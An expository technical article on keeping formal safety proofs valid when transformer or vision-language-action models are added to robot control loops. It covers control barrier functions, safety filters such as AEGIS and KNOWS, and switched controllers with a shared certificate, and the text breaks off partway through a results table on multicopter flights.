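# Combining transformer models with formally verified safe controllers without losing the safety proof

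## What a controller's safety proof says and assumes

A controller is a program or circuit that steers a physical system. It measures what the system is doing, computes a command, sends it to the motors or valves, and then measures again. This loop is called feedback. Control engineers call the steered system the plant, whether it is a chemical works, a car or a robot arm. They also use "plant" for the equations that describe how the system responds to commands.

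Engineers trust most controllers because of testing, but a verified controller has stronger support, a mathematical proof that the system it controls will meet a stated property, such as never coming within half a metre of a wall, as long as certain assumptions hold. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, have no such proof, but they can do things that verified controllers cannot, such as following written instructions or interpreting camera images, so engineers would like to combine the two. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys these attempts and identifies the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Whether a controller's existing proof still holds after a transformer is added depends on what the proof assumes.

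### Safe sets and certificates

The state of a plant is the list of numbers that, together with the commands to come, fixes its future. Take a robot that drives towards a wall. Its state is a single number, the distance d to the wall in metres. Every tenth of a second the controller picks a speed u between -1 and 1 m/s, where a negative speed means backing away, and the robot moves according to

d(next) = d - 0.1u.

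The robot must keep d at or above 0.5 m.

In most plants, some states meet the requirement now but make a later violation unavoidable. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is well inside a race track but going too fast to stop or turn before it leaves. The paper therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains all states that meet the requirement now, from a safe set, which is a part of the constraint set in which the plant can remain forever. The largest safe set computed for the car shrinks inward from the edges of the track as the speed rises. A safe set is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. The wall robot can stop within one step, so its safe set is the whole constraint set.

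Checking forward invariance directly would mean following every possible trajectory forever. A certificate replaces this with a condition that one can check state by state. For safety, the certificate is a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For the robot, h = d - 0.5, the margin left before the limit.

### The barrier condition

What remains is a rule about how fast h may fall. Researchers first worked out such rules for plants that evolve continuously, and Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried them over to plants that move in steps. The usual form, which Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, set out, is

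h(next) ≥ (1 - γ) h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The number γ is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that the plant may use up in one step. With γ = 1, the plant may reach the edge of the safe set in a single step, while a small γ forces it to approach the edge gradually. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the inequality.

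The proof that the rule works is a short induction. Suppose the plant starts with h ≥ 0. If h ≥ 0 at step k, then (1 - γ)h is also non-negative at that step, because 1 - γ is never negative. The barrier condition keeps h at step k + 1 at or above that value, so h is non-negative at step k + 1 and, by induction, at every later step. Chaining the inequalities also shows that h after k steps is at least (1 - γ)^k times its starting value. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, explain the theorem by noting that the margin can decay no faster than a geometric sequence that never drops below zero.

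For the robot, h(next) = h - 0.1u. With γ = 0.2 the condition reads h - 0.1u ≥ 0.8h, which simplifies to

u ≤ 2h.

Two metres from the wall, the margin is 1.5 m and the rule has no effect, because it allows 3 m/s and the robot can't drive that fast. The rule starts to limit the robot's speed at d = 1.0 m. At d = 0.7 m the limit is 0.4 m/s, and if the robot drives at the limit from there on, its margin falls from 0.20 m to 0.16 m to 0.128 m. After one second about 2 cm remain, and the robot keeps approaching the half-metre line without ever crossing it.

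The condition has to hold at every state in the safe set, not only on the boundary, because a plant that moves in steps can jump over the boundary. At d = 0.55 m, for example, a full-speed step takes the robot to 0.45 m without it ever being measured at the 0.5 m boundary. In continuous time, checking the boundary is enough, by a theorem of Nagumo from the 1940s, because a continuous path has to pass through the boundary to leave the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) recounts the theorem's history.

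The discrete-time definition covers safety only at each step, and Wang and colleagues flag the time between steps as a practical gap. Here the robot stays safe between steps because it holds one speed for the whole step, so its distance changes steadily from one safe value to another.

### Safety and stability

Proofs of safety and proofs of stability establish different things, though they are easily confused. Ames and colleagues trace the difference to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness, where safety means that bad things do not happen and liveness means that good things eventually do. Forward invariance is a safety property. Asymptotic stability, in which the plant returns to a target after a disturbance and settles there, is a liveness property.

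Stability has its own certificate, the Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. In discrete time its condition fits on one line:

V(next) ≤ (1 - α) V(now), with 0 < α < 1.

The Lyapunov condition looks like the barrier condition with the inequality reversed, but it requires V to fall at every step until the plant reaches the target. The barrier condition only limits how much h may fall, so h need not fall at all.

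The wall robot can be stable or safe without being both. Suppose it follows u = 2(d - 0.4), capped at its top speed. Near the target, its distance from the 0.4 m point shrinks by a fifth at every step, so the controller is stable, but it is unsafe because it drives the robot past the half-metre limit. A robot that moves back and forth forever between one metre and three metres from the wall is safe but not stable, because it never settles.

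*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an asymptotically stable set is forward invariant, so a Lyapunov function can serve as a safety certificate if one of its level sets fits inside the safe set. Ames and colleagues consider this overly restrictive because it makes every smaller level set invariant too. A robot with its target at 2 m could then never back up from 1.9 m to 1.8 m, even though 1.8 m is safe. Many designs instead use two certificates, a Lyapunov function V for stability and a barrier function for safety. Zeng and colleagues describe a controller that applies both conditions. Where the two conflict, a slack term relaxes the stability condition and lets V grow, while the barrier condition stays fixed.

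Adding a transformer to the control loop can invalidate a verified controller's stability proof but leave its safety proof intact, or the reverse, so it matters which of the two properties was proved.

### The assumptions

The induction takes a few lines of algebra. Each line leans on a fact about the machine that the algebra cannot check:

1. The plant equations are right. Each step brings the robot exactly 0.1u closer to the wall.
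2. The controller has the true state.
3. At every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies the barrier condition.
4. The controller finds such a command in time for the step.
5. The plant receives that command, unaltered.

The induction also requires the plant to start inside the safe set. This is easy to ensure once, when an operator switches the machine on, but harder if control later passes from one controller to another.

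Equations are never exactly right. Suppose the floor slopes and each step can carry the robot up to 1 cm further than the equation predicts. A robot at the speed limit then has h(next) = 0.8h - 0.01 in the worst case, and its margin can fall to -0.05 m, where the speed rule moves the robot back as fast as the slope carries it forward. The guaranteed distance therefore drops from 0.50 m to 0.45 m. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves the general case: if the error in the plant model has a known bound, a somewhat larger set stays forward invariant. The enlargement, measured in h, is the resulting error in h divided by the permitted decay fraction (here 0.01 / 0.2). To restore the full 0.50 m, an engineer can allow for the error in advance by requiring u ≤ 2h - 0.1. Wang and colleagues use the term "robust" for certificates of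 this kind, which require safety under every disturbance in a bounded set.

These guarantees require the disturbances to be bounded. Cosner and colleagues note that if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as with Gaussian noise, a plant that runs forever will leave any bounded safe set with probability one, because a large enough disturbance will eventually occur. One can then prove only that the plant is unlikely to leave within a given number of steps.

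An error in the measured state is harder to detect. Suppose the distance sensor reads 5 cm too long. The controller computes its margin from the reading and slows the robot as the reading nears 0.50 m, when the true distance is close to 0.45 m. Every inequality the controller checks is satisfied, and nothing inside the loop reveals the error.

The wall robot always has a permitted command because it can stop instantly, and standing still satisfies the rule. A robot with inertia may not have one. Suppose the robot can slow down by at most 1 m/s², so that it needs half a metre to stop from its full speed of 1 m/s. If it is moving at full speed with only 0.2 m of margin, even the hardest braking leaves about 0.1 m after the next step, but the rule requires 0.16 m, so no available command satisfies it. The function h = d - 0.5 is therefore no longer a control barrier function for this robot,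 and a valid one would have to take speed into account. Zeng and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which lowering the permitted decay rate makes a system safer but also makes it more likely that the states the system can reach and the states the condition permits do not overlap.

A late command can be as bad as a wrong one. At d = 1.0 m, full speed is a permitted command. If the next command takes a second to arrive and the robot holds its last speed in the meantime, it travels a metre and hits the wall. According to Du and Chan, the inner loops of real controllers run at millisecond rates, while a supervising language model makes decisions at intervals of seconds to minutes.

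Anything between the controller and the motor can violate the assumption that the command reaches the plant unaltered. A smoothing routine, or a second program that adds its own correction, can turn a permitted command of 0.2 m/s into 0.5 m/s.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes in a sequence and produces an output that depends on all of it. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for readers who know control theory. The model first represents the input as tokens, which may stand for pieces of words, patches of an image or past sensor readings. Each token becomes a vector of numbers that also encodes its position in the sequence.

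The vectors then exchange information through attention. From each token's vector the model computes three more, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with matrices whose entries come from training. To update token i, the model takes the inner product of its query with the key of every token j it may attend to and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives a score s(i, j). The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

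w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [sum over all m of exp(s(i, m))],

and the result for token i is the average of the value vectors under these weights. The weights are positive and sum to one. With two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, for instance, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. (Linear attention, a variant, does without the softmax and so can run with a memory of fixed size.) A transformer runs several such averages side by side, adds the result to the original vectors, rescales them, and passes each one through a small conventional neural network. It repeats the whole block many times over.

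The last stage depends on the task. To write text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities with another softmax, selects one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. To control a machine, it can either decode such tokens into numbers or use a final linear map to output a number directly, such as the speed u. A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces robot actions in this way from camera images and a written instruction.

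A safety proof depends more on which outputs are possible than on how good they usually are. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a transformer can produce any string of tokens unless the selection rule discards unlikely ones, as some rules do. A final linear map doesn't confine u to the range from -1 to 1, let alone to 2h. An engineer has to impose such limits from outside or prove that they hold.

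### A test for combinations

A verified controller's safety proof still applies when the controller is combined with a transformer if every assumption of the proof holds for every output the transformer could produce.

The second "every" is deliberately strict, because a single step that breaks a hypothesis invalidates the induction. At ten steps a second, a model that breaks a hypothesis in one step out of a thousand does so 36 times an hour. If a model drives the robot directly and commands 0.9 m/s at d = 0.6 m, the robot is at 0.51 m after one step and 0.42 m after two. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar standard for AI systems in general. The strongest guarantee it considers is a formal proof that covers all inputs, and it states that this proof holds only relative to a mathematical model of the world. The test is limited in the same way,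 because it checks whether the transformer has damaged the proof but not whether the plant equations are correct.

Which hypothesis is in danger depends on where the transformer sits.

| Position of the transformer | Assumption at stake | A failure at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream, proposing commands to a safety filter | The controller finds a permitted command in time | The filter waits for a late proposal while the robot drives on at its old speed |
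| Choosing among verified controllers | The plant starts inside the safe set of the controller now in charge, so that a permitted command exists | The model picks a controller verified only for distances above 1 m when the robot is at 0.7 m |
| Adding to the control signal | The plant receives the controller's command | A permitted 0.2 m/s becomes 0.5 m/s |
| Observing the state | The controller has the true state | The model reports 1.0 m when the distance is 0.6 m, and full speed appears permitted |
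| Downstream, altering the controller's output | The plant receives the controller's command | A command to stop comes out as forward motion |

A transformer affects the safety proof least when it only proposes commands to a safety filter. Whatever the model proposes, the filter passes on the nearest command that satisfies the barrier condition. The proof therefore does not depend on the quality of the proposal, and only the proposal's timing can compromise safety.

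Du and Chan rank the positions differently, by closeness to the fast control loop. They judge a model that interprets information or estimates the state the easiest to certify, because it is farthest from the loop, and a model that issues commands itself the hardest. This is a reasonable ranking of how much assurance each arrangement has without a filter, and their estimator often only translates a written goal into a formal one. But the ranking is misleading when the proof relies on the model's estimate of the state. If that estimate is wrong, a filter that computes its limit from it cannot catch the error, whereas a model that issues a command at every step can be harmless behind a filter that has the true state. Which of the proof's assumptions a model affects is therefore a better guide than how close the model is to the control loop.

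They also propose treating a model's mistakes as a disturbance that a well-designed loop can absorb. This is sound when the disturbance has a hard limit, as it did with the sloping floor. Their bound is probabilistic, so large errors are rare but possible, and they present the resulting guarantee as a design template rather than a theorem. The guarantee does not yet pass the test above. Clipping the model's contribution to a fixed range before it enters the loop would supply the hard limit, and the loss of margin could then be calculated as before.

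If a combination fails the test, the old proof no longer applies to it. The combination may still be safe, but showing this requires a new proof whose assumptions include a bound on the transformer's output.

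## Putting a transformer before a safety filter

The easiest way to pass the test is to let the transformer only propose commands and give a verified safety filter the last word.

### The filter as an optimisation problem

At each step the filter looks for the permitted command nearest to the proposed one:

minimise |u - u_prop|² over the available commands u,
subject to h(next) ≥ (1 - γ) h(now).

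Here u_prop is the proposed command, and h(next) is the margin the plant equations predict if the plant receives u. If u_prop already satisfies the condition, it is the nearest permitted command, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

The wall robot's permitted commands run from -1 m/s up to 2h or 1 m/s, whichever is smaller, so its filter only has to cap the speed. Suppose the robot is at d = 0.8 m and the model proposes 1.0 m/s. The margin h is 0.30 m, so the filter lowers the command to 0.6 m/s. The robot moves 6 cm and h falls to 0.24 m, which is four fifths of its previous value, as the condition requires. If the model keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the filter lowers the command to 0.48 m/s at the next step and 0.384 m/s at the one after.

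A robot arm's command has several components, and the barrier condition usually limits a combination of them. If the condition is linear in the command, one can write it as a·u ≥ b, where the vector a and the number b depend on the state. The problem is then a quadratic program (QP), a type that standard software solves quickly. With a single constraint and no other limits, the solution is a formula:

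u = u_prop + max(0, b - a·u_prop) a / |a|².

The filter adds only the motion in the direction a that the proposal lacks. It does not change motion at right angles to a, such as sliding along the side of an obstacle.

For plants that move in steps, h(next) is often not linear in u. Designers then tend to use a linear approximation, which keeps the problem fast to solve but can let h fall slightly further than the condition allows. The proof still holds only if the designer bounds the approximation error and adds that bound to the condition, as with the sloping floor.

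### Why the quality of the proposal does not matter

The inductive proof that h stays non-negative assumes only that the command satisfies the barrier condition. The filter enforces this condition for any proposal u_prop, and u_prop appears nowhere else in the proof. The theorem therefore holds for every sequence of proposals, including random ones and ones an attacker has chosen to cause a collision. An operator can retrain the transformer or replace it with one a hundred times larger without redoing the proof. Du and Chan likewise write that filters cap the effect of a model's error "regardless of its origin".

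The proof doesn't depend on the objective either. Choosing the nearest permitted command keeps the result close to the command the model proposed, but any other permitted command would be just as safe. The model can even set the decay fraction. In a multi-robot example in *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026), a neural network outputs both a proposed command and the gains that determine how fast the robots may approach an obstacle. For the wall robot, this would mean a new γ at every step, and the induction still works as long as the filter keeps γ between 0 and 1.

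This independence has two conditions. First, the filter needs a numerical proposal, so if the model's output can't be decoded into numbers, the filter must substitute a default, which can be any value, such as zero. Second, every model command that affects safety must pass through the filter. Filters for robot arms may correct the arm's motion but pass the command to open or close the gripper through unchanged. If the gripper then picks up a long bottle, a filter that computes distances from the shape of the empty gripper does not protect the bottle from collisions.

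Above all, the model must not supply the data the filter uses to build its constraint. If a model can remove an obstacle from the filter's list, it can drive the robot into that obstacle without violating any inequality the filter checks.

### AEGIS, a filter for a robot arm

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that puts a filter of this kind after a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The main experiments used the VLA model π0.5, in a version trained for LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. The model outputs velocities for the gripper at the end of the arm and a command to open or close it. AEGIS does not change the model's weights.

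A barrier function for an arm needs the shape and position of the obstacle, which camera images do not directly provide. AEGIS obtains them in stages:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and an image and names the one object most likely to obstruct the arm, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector, GroundingDINO, draws a box around that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into a cloud of points in space.
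4. After discarding outliers, the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points.

Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper. The function h is the shortest distance between the two, and a QP with one linear constraint corrects the velocity whenever h would fall too fast. AEGIS uses the continuous-time form of the barrier condition, in which h may fall at a rate of at most 10h per second. The simulated controller acts 20 times a second, so if the rate stays constant during a step, the arm can use up half its remaining margin, which corresponds to γ = 0.5.

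The original LIBERO tasks involve few collisions, so Hu and colleagues built a harder benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 of the tasks. At Level I the obstacle is close to the target object, and at Level II it blocks the path. They ran each of the 32 resulting scenarios 50 times, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision does not end an episode, so a robot can knock something over and still complete its task.

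When the model controlled only the gripper's position, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. When the model also controlled rotation, collision-free episodes rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Task success went up because collisions often spoil the task, for example when a toppled obstacle hides the target. The exception was the Long suite, where the arm has to place two objects in turn and task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with rotation included.

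The filter added 0.356 ms to each step, under 2% of the control cycle. Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a physical arm. In their video of the comparison, the unfiltered model hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them.

Their theorem states that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the two start apart and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle. It covers only one obstacle and only the gripper, not the forearm or elbow. It also assumes continuous time, so it does not by itself account for a controller that acts in steps.

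AEGIS does not always meet the theorem's conditions. To remove outliers, it drops the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud, which can cut off part of the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors in identifying and locating the obstacle, and some to the unprotected parts of the arm. These collisions do not contradict the theorem, because they happen when its assumptions do not hold.

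### Moving obstacles and longer predictions

AEGIS identifies its obstacle once, at the start of an episode, because a vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter called KNOWS that can follow moving obstacles, using a small, fast detector to track every object in the scene. The filter still has to distinguish the object the robot is supposed to touch from the obstacles, because otherwise it would stop the gripper from reaching that object.

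KNOWS takes this information from π0.5's attention heads, the weighted averages that a transformer layer computes in parallel. Park and colleagues found a few heads that put much of their weight on the part of the image showing the object the arm is approaching. KNOWS reads one of these heads, exempts the object it indicates, and turns every other object into a constraint. If no object stands out clearly, KNOWS exempts none.

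To test it, Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. Averaged over the four suites, the unfiltered model collided in 76% of these episodes, compared with 71% for a filter that located the obstacle only at the start and 27% for KNOWS. The robot completed the task without a collision in 21% of episodes with no filter, 26% with the start-only filter and 56% with KNOWS. When obstacles stood still, the start-only filter did slightly better than KNOWS, at 59% against 57%, but it had the obstacle's true position from the simulator.

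KNOWS has a weaker guarantee than AEGIS. Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. Its QP uses a linear approximation of the discrete-time condition, and a separate controller carries out the commanded gripper motion with an error that they measured only through its effect on collisions. The filter in KNOWS is also no longer independent of the proposer. If the attention head points to the wrong object, the filter exempts a real obstacle. Retraining the model could change what the head responds to, so an engineer who replaces the model has to check the filter again.

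The filters described so far correct one action at a time, after the model has finished. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, instead apply the barrier condition while the model is still generating its actions. π0.5 generates actions by flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of the next ten actions and refines them in ten small steps, each in a direction that the network computes. After each step, English and colleagues predict the ten gripper positions that the current actions would produce and check the barrier condition between each position and the next. If the condition fails anywhere, a solver finds the smallest change to the ten actions that restores it, and the network continues from the corrected actions. The arm can therefore start steering around an obstacle several actions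 before reaching it.

On SafeLIBERO, this method kept 82.8% of episodes free of collisions and completed 81.6% of tasks, against 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On the Long suite it completed 76.8%, against 43.8%. Episodes averaged 300 steps instead of 262. The comparison is uneven, however, because English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to estimate them from images. That advantage could explain the whole five-point difference in collisions, but it is less obvious that it could explain the much larger difference on the Long suite.

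The last correction comes after the last refinement, so whenever the solver succeeds, the finished actions satisfy the constraints regardless of what the network computed. In this respect the method is still a safety filter. However, it can overstate the clearance because, to save computation, it measures from a point on the gripper's surface in the direction of the obstacle, which is not always the closest point. The arm also executes all ten actions using predicted positions. If each step could carry the wall robot 1 cm further than predicted, ten steps without a new measurement could put it 10 cm off.

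Both experiments suggest that poor perception is not the only reason AEGIS still collides. The start-only filter that Park and colleagues tested had the obstacle's true position and still collided in about 21% of episodes with static obstacles. English and colleagues also used true positions, and 17% of their episodes had collisions. Both filters protect only the gripper, so the rest of the arm probably accounts for a good part of these collisions. *VLPSA* (2026) and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) address the problem of protecting more of the robot's body.

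### How a filtered system fails

If h is a valid control barrier function and the plant is in the safe set, a permitted command always exists. When the solver finds none, one of the proof's assumptions has already failed. h may not account for the plant's physical limits, as with h = d - 0.5 for the robot that needs half a metre to stop. The plant may also have left the safe set, or a sensor reading may have jumped. Some designs then relax the barrier condition so that the solver can return an answer, but the proof no longer applies from that step on.

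KNOWS responds with an emergency stop, which commands zero motion. This is safe for a machine that can stop instantly among stationary obstacles. It does not protect a machine whose momentum keeps it moving, or an arm that a moving obstacle is about to hit. Such systems need a backup controller with its own safety proof.

Constraints can also be satisfiable one at a time but not together. Suppose a cart approaches the wall robot from behind at 0.5 m/s, and the robot must keep half a metre from the cart as well as from the wall. Write h1 for the margin to the wall and h2 for the margin to the cart. With γ = 0.2 in both conditions, the robot must satisfy

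u ≤ 2h1 and u ≥ 0.5 - 2h2.

If both margins are 0.10 m, the wall limits the robot to 0.2 m/s and the cart requires at least 0.3 m/s. No speed satisfies both, although h1 and h2 are each valid barrier functions on their own. The range of permitted speeds shrinks as the cart closes in, which gives some warning, and vanishes when the two margins add up to less than 0.25 m. KNOWS can run into such a conflict between obstacles because it has a constraint for each object. AEGIS cannot, because it has only one constraint, but it also guards against only one obstacle.

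Whether a late command is dangerous depends on which part of the system is late. If the transformer is slow, the filter can reuse the last proposal and filter it again with the new state. The wall robot then slows down just as it did when the model kept proposing 1.0 m/s, and it stays safe however long the model takes. If the filter stalls and the robot keeps following the last filtered command, the safety guarantee is lost, as it was for the robot that held full speed for a second and hit the wall.

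An engineer should therefore run the filter on its own clock so that it never waits for the model. For the same reason, when a model outputs eight or ten actions at once, the filter should check each one as it is executed. The filter's running time also needs a firm limit. AEGIS has plenty of time to spare, but the software that KNOWS adds to the model took 49.3 ms on average in a control cycle of 50 ms, so even small variations in timing would make some commands late.

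The remaining failure is that a filtered robot can stay safe forever without finishing its task, even when every assumption holds. Standing still satisfies the wall robot's barrier condition at every state, and h contains no information about the goal, so the theorem also holds for a robot that never moves. If the robot is told to press a switch 0.4 m from the wall, the filter will correctly prevent it from reaching the switch.

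More often, the goal is reachable but an obstacle blocks the direct route. The model keeps proposing to go straight ahead, and the filter keeps removing the forward motion. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how such corrections can hold a robot at the edge of an obstacle without giving it a way round. When this happens, the filter changes the proposal by a large amount at every step, h stays close to zero, and the robot hardly moves, all of which are easy to log. The paper changes the filter's objective to favour commands that follow a route round the obstacle, and keeps the barrier condition as a hard constraint. The safety proof still applies because it holds for any objective, but favouring a route does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal.

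*SafeDojo* (2026), which compares ways of making VLA models safer, gives a clear example of safety without success. In one Level I task, the arm had to put a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it. With the AEGIS filter, the model avoided collisions in every episode but never completed the task. Without a filter, it completed the task in 38% of episodes.

### Whether filtering makes the model behave worse

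A common objection to safety filters is that they damage the behaviour they are supposed to protect. A VLA model learns from demonstrations in which no filter intervened, so each correction can put the robot in a situation that the training data did not cover. Hu and colleagues observed this with AEGIS, which sometimes lifted the arm higher than it usually went in the demonstrations. The model then behaved erratically and failed to return to the task.

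The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *SafeDojo*, which applied AEGIS to OpenVLA-OFT, another transformer-based VLA model. Its version had been trained on collision-free demonstrations from SafeLIBERO. The table compares these results with those from the π0.5 experiments. The KNOWS figures and the collision figures for OpenVLA-OFT are averages of the published results for each suite or task.

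| System | Collision-free, unfiltered | Collision-free, filtered | Task success, unfiltered | Task success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS on π0.5, position only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| AEGIS on π0.5, with rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| KNOWS on π0.5, static obstacles | 17.7% | 72.6% | 56.4% | 69.3% |
| KNOWS on π0.5, moving obstacles | 23.8% | 73.1% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
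| Constrained flow matching on π0.5 | 18.7% | 82.8% | 50.9% | 81.6% |
| AEGIS on OpenVLA-OFT, Level I | 63.9% | 81.5% | 52.1% | 32.4% |
| AEGIS on OpenVLA-OFT, Level II | 70.6% | 88.5% | 52.1% | 33.1% |

Every filter reduced collisions. Task success rose or held steady with π0.5 but fell sharply with OpenVLA-OFT. The share of Level I episodes that OpenVLA-OFT completed without a collision fell from 39.0% to 28.5%, although a filter should raise it.

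A plausible explanation is that a filter helps by preventing collisions that would have ruined the attempt, but hurts by pushing the robot into situations unlike those the model was trained on. Unfiltered π0.5 collided in about four episodes out of five, so the filter had many collisions to prevent. With OpenVLA-OFT, which had already learned to avoid most obstacles, it had fewer to prevent but could disturb the robot just as much. Results on the Long suite fit this explanation. KNOWS lowered task success there at all three levels, for example from 58.5% to 49.0% at Level I, and longer tasks give the disturbances more time to accumulate.

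None of these experiments separates the two effects, and the models differ in more than their collision rates. *SafeDojo* also proposes a competing method, so its AEGIS results would be more convincing if another group repeated them. In its trials on physical arms, AEGIS raised collision-free completions from 10% to 16%, while total completions barely changed, from 20% to 18%. With only 50 trials per method, these results are inconclusive.

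The objection is about usefulness and doesn't affect the safety proof, because a confused model's proposals still go through the filter. But it gives engineers a reason to improve the model too. *SafeDojo* proposes training the model to avoid collisions by having it practise in a video simulator. At Level I, the retrained model completed the task without a collision in 53.3% of episodes, nearly twice as many as OpenVLA-OFT with AEGIS. However, it avoided collisions in only about 73% of all episodes, compared with 82% for the filtered model, and its training does not bound what it might do next. Engineers can also put a filter after the retrained model without changing the filter's proof.

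## Letting a transformer choose among certified controllers

A safety filter accepts any command and corrects it at every step. In a second approach, the transformer upstream only chooses among options that engineers certified in advance: a controller, a set of gains (the numbers that fix how strongly a controller reacts to an error) or a moment to switch. The chosen controller, not the transformer, then computes the commands.

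Confining a transformer to such a list is easy. The software reads only the scores of the listed options and picks the highest, so the result is a valid option whatever the network computes. If the model's output is late, the current controller keeps running. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) ranks AI agents by how much of a controller they may change while it runs, and puts this kind of choice at the third of five levels. The plant and its controllers then form a switched system, and the open question is whether a bad sequence of valid choices can cause harm.

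### Why separate certificates are not enough

Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (x1, x2) and the target is (0, 0). Controller 1 multiplies the state by A1 at each step and controller 2 multiplies it by A2, where

A1 = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A2 = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Controller 1 therefore turns (x1, x2) into (2x2, 0), and controller 2 turns it into (0, 2x1). Either one, applied twice, brings every state to zero. But if the state starts at (1, 0) and the controllers alternate, beginning with controller 2, it goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0). It doubles in size at every step, so at ten steps a second it is 1,024 times as large after one second.

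Each controller can double the state on its first step before removing it on the second, and alternating them repeats the first step forever.

Safety proofs fail in the same way. Suppose x1 and x2 must both stay between -4 and 4. Controller 1's safe set has x1 between -4 and 4 and x2 between -2 and 2, and controller 2's safe set swaps these ranges. The state (2, 0) is in both sets. Controller 2 moves it to (0, 4), which is within the limits but outside controller 1's safe set. If the model now picks controller 1, the next state is (8, 0), which is outside the limits. Both proofs are correct, but each assumes that the plant is inside the controller's safe set when that controller takes over, and the switch to controller 1 violates this assumption.

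Testing many switching patterns does not prove stability under all of them. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) gives four matrices that are stable under every periodic pattern but not under arbitrary switching. A transformer's choices depend on its whole input and need not be periodic.

### One certificate for all options

The gap closes if all controllers share one certificate, a common Lyapunov function V that meets the Lyapunov condition under every controller in the library. Whichever controller the model picks, V falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step, so the stability proof holds for every sequence of choices, just as a filter's safety proof holds for every sequence of proposals. *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (Liberzon, 2023) gives the continuous-time version of the argument. A level set of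 V that fits inside the constraint set is a safe set for the whole library, as it would be for a single controller.

For safety alone, it is enough that the controllers share a barrier function. The wall robot could have three controllers, u = 0.5h, u = h and u = 2h, each capped at 1 m/s. All three satisfy u ≤ 2h, so the robot never crosses the half-metre line even if a transformer switches among them at every step. The transformer might choose based on a written instruction to hurry or take care.

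For linear controllers, engineers usually look for a quadratic function V = xᵀPx, with one matrix P shared by all the controllers. This gives one matrix inequality per controller, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Such a P always exists if the controllers' matrices are stable and commute, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A1 and A2 do not commute, and they have no common Lyapunov function of any form, because V would have to keep falling as the state moved away from the target.

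### A certified library for a multicopter

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of this kind for a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers there. The state consists of 14 tracking errors: position and its first three derivatives along each axis, plus heading and turning rate. The team combined three degrees of aggressiveness on each axis with three settings for heading to get 81 sets of gains. They found one matrix P that satisfies the Lyapunov inequality for all 81.

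The chooser was a deep Q-network (DQN), a small neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each option and picks the highest. Its reward contained no safety term. The theorem makes no assumption about the chooser, so the guarantee covers the random choices the DQN makes during training, and a transformer could replace the DQN without a new proof.

The theorem states that if V starts at or below a certain level, it stays there under any switching, which keeps the tracking errors within set limits. It assumes that the equations match the aircraft exactly, the motors never reach their limits, and the planned path is smooth. It doesn't cover sensing delay. In 700 simulated flights that met the assumptions, some starting at 90% of the permitted level and some with random switching, V never exceeded that level.

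Tsai and colleagues then deliberately broke the assumptions. They counted a flight as safe if the aircraft kept its height, stayed within 6 m sideways and tilted by less than about 60 degrees. They counted it as on time if the aircraft reached the goal and slowed down within 3.66 seconds. They compared the DQN with one fixed controller from the library, and with a second DQN that chose from 81 other controllers. Each of these 81 was stable on its own, but the same search found no shared P for them. Each cell gives the percentage of safe flights, then the percentage on time.

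| Condition | Fixed controller | DQN, shared certificate | DQN, no shared certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
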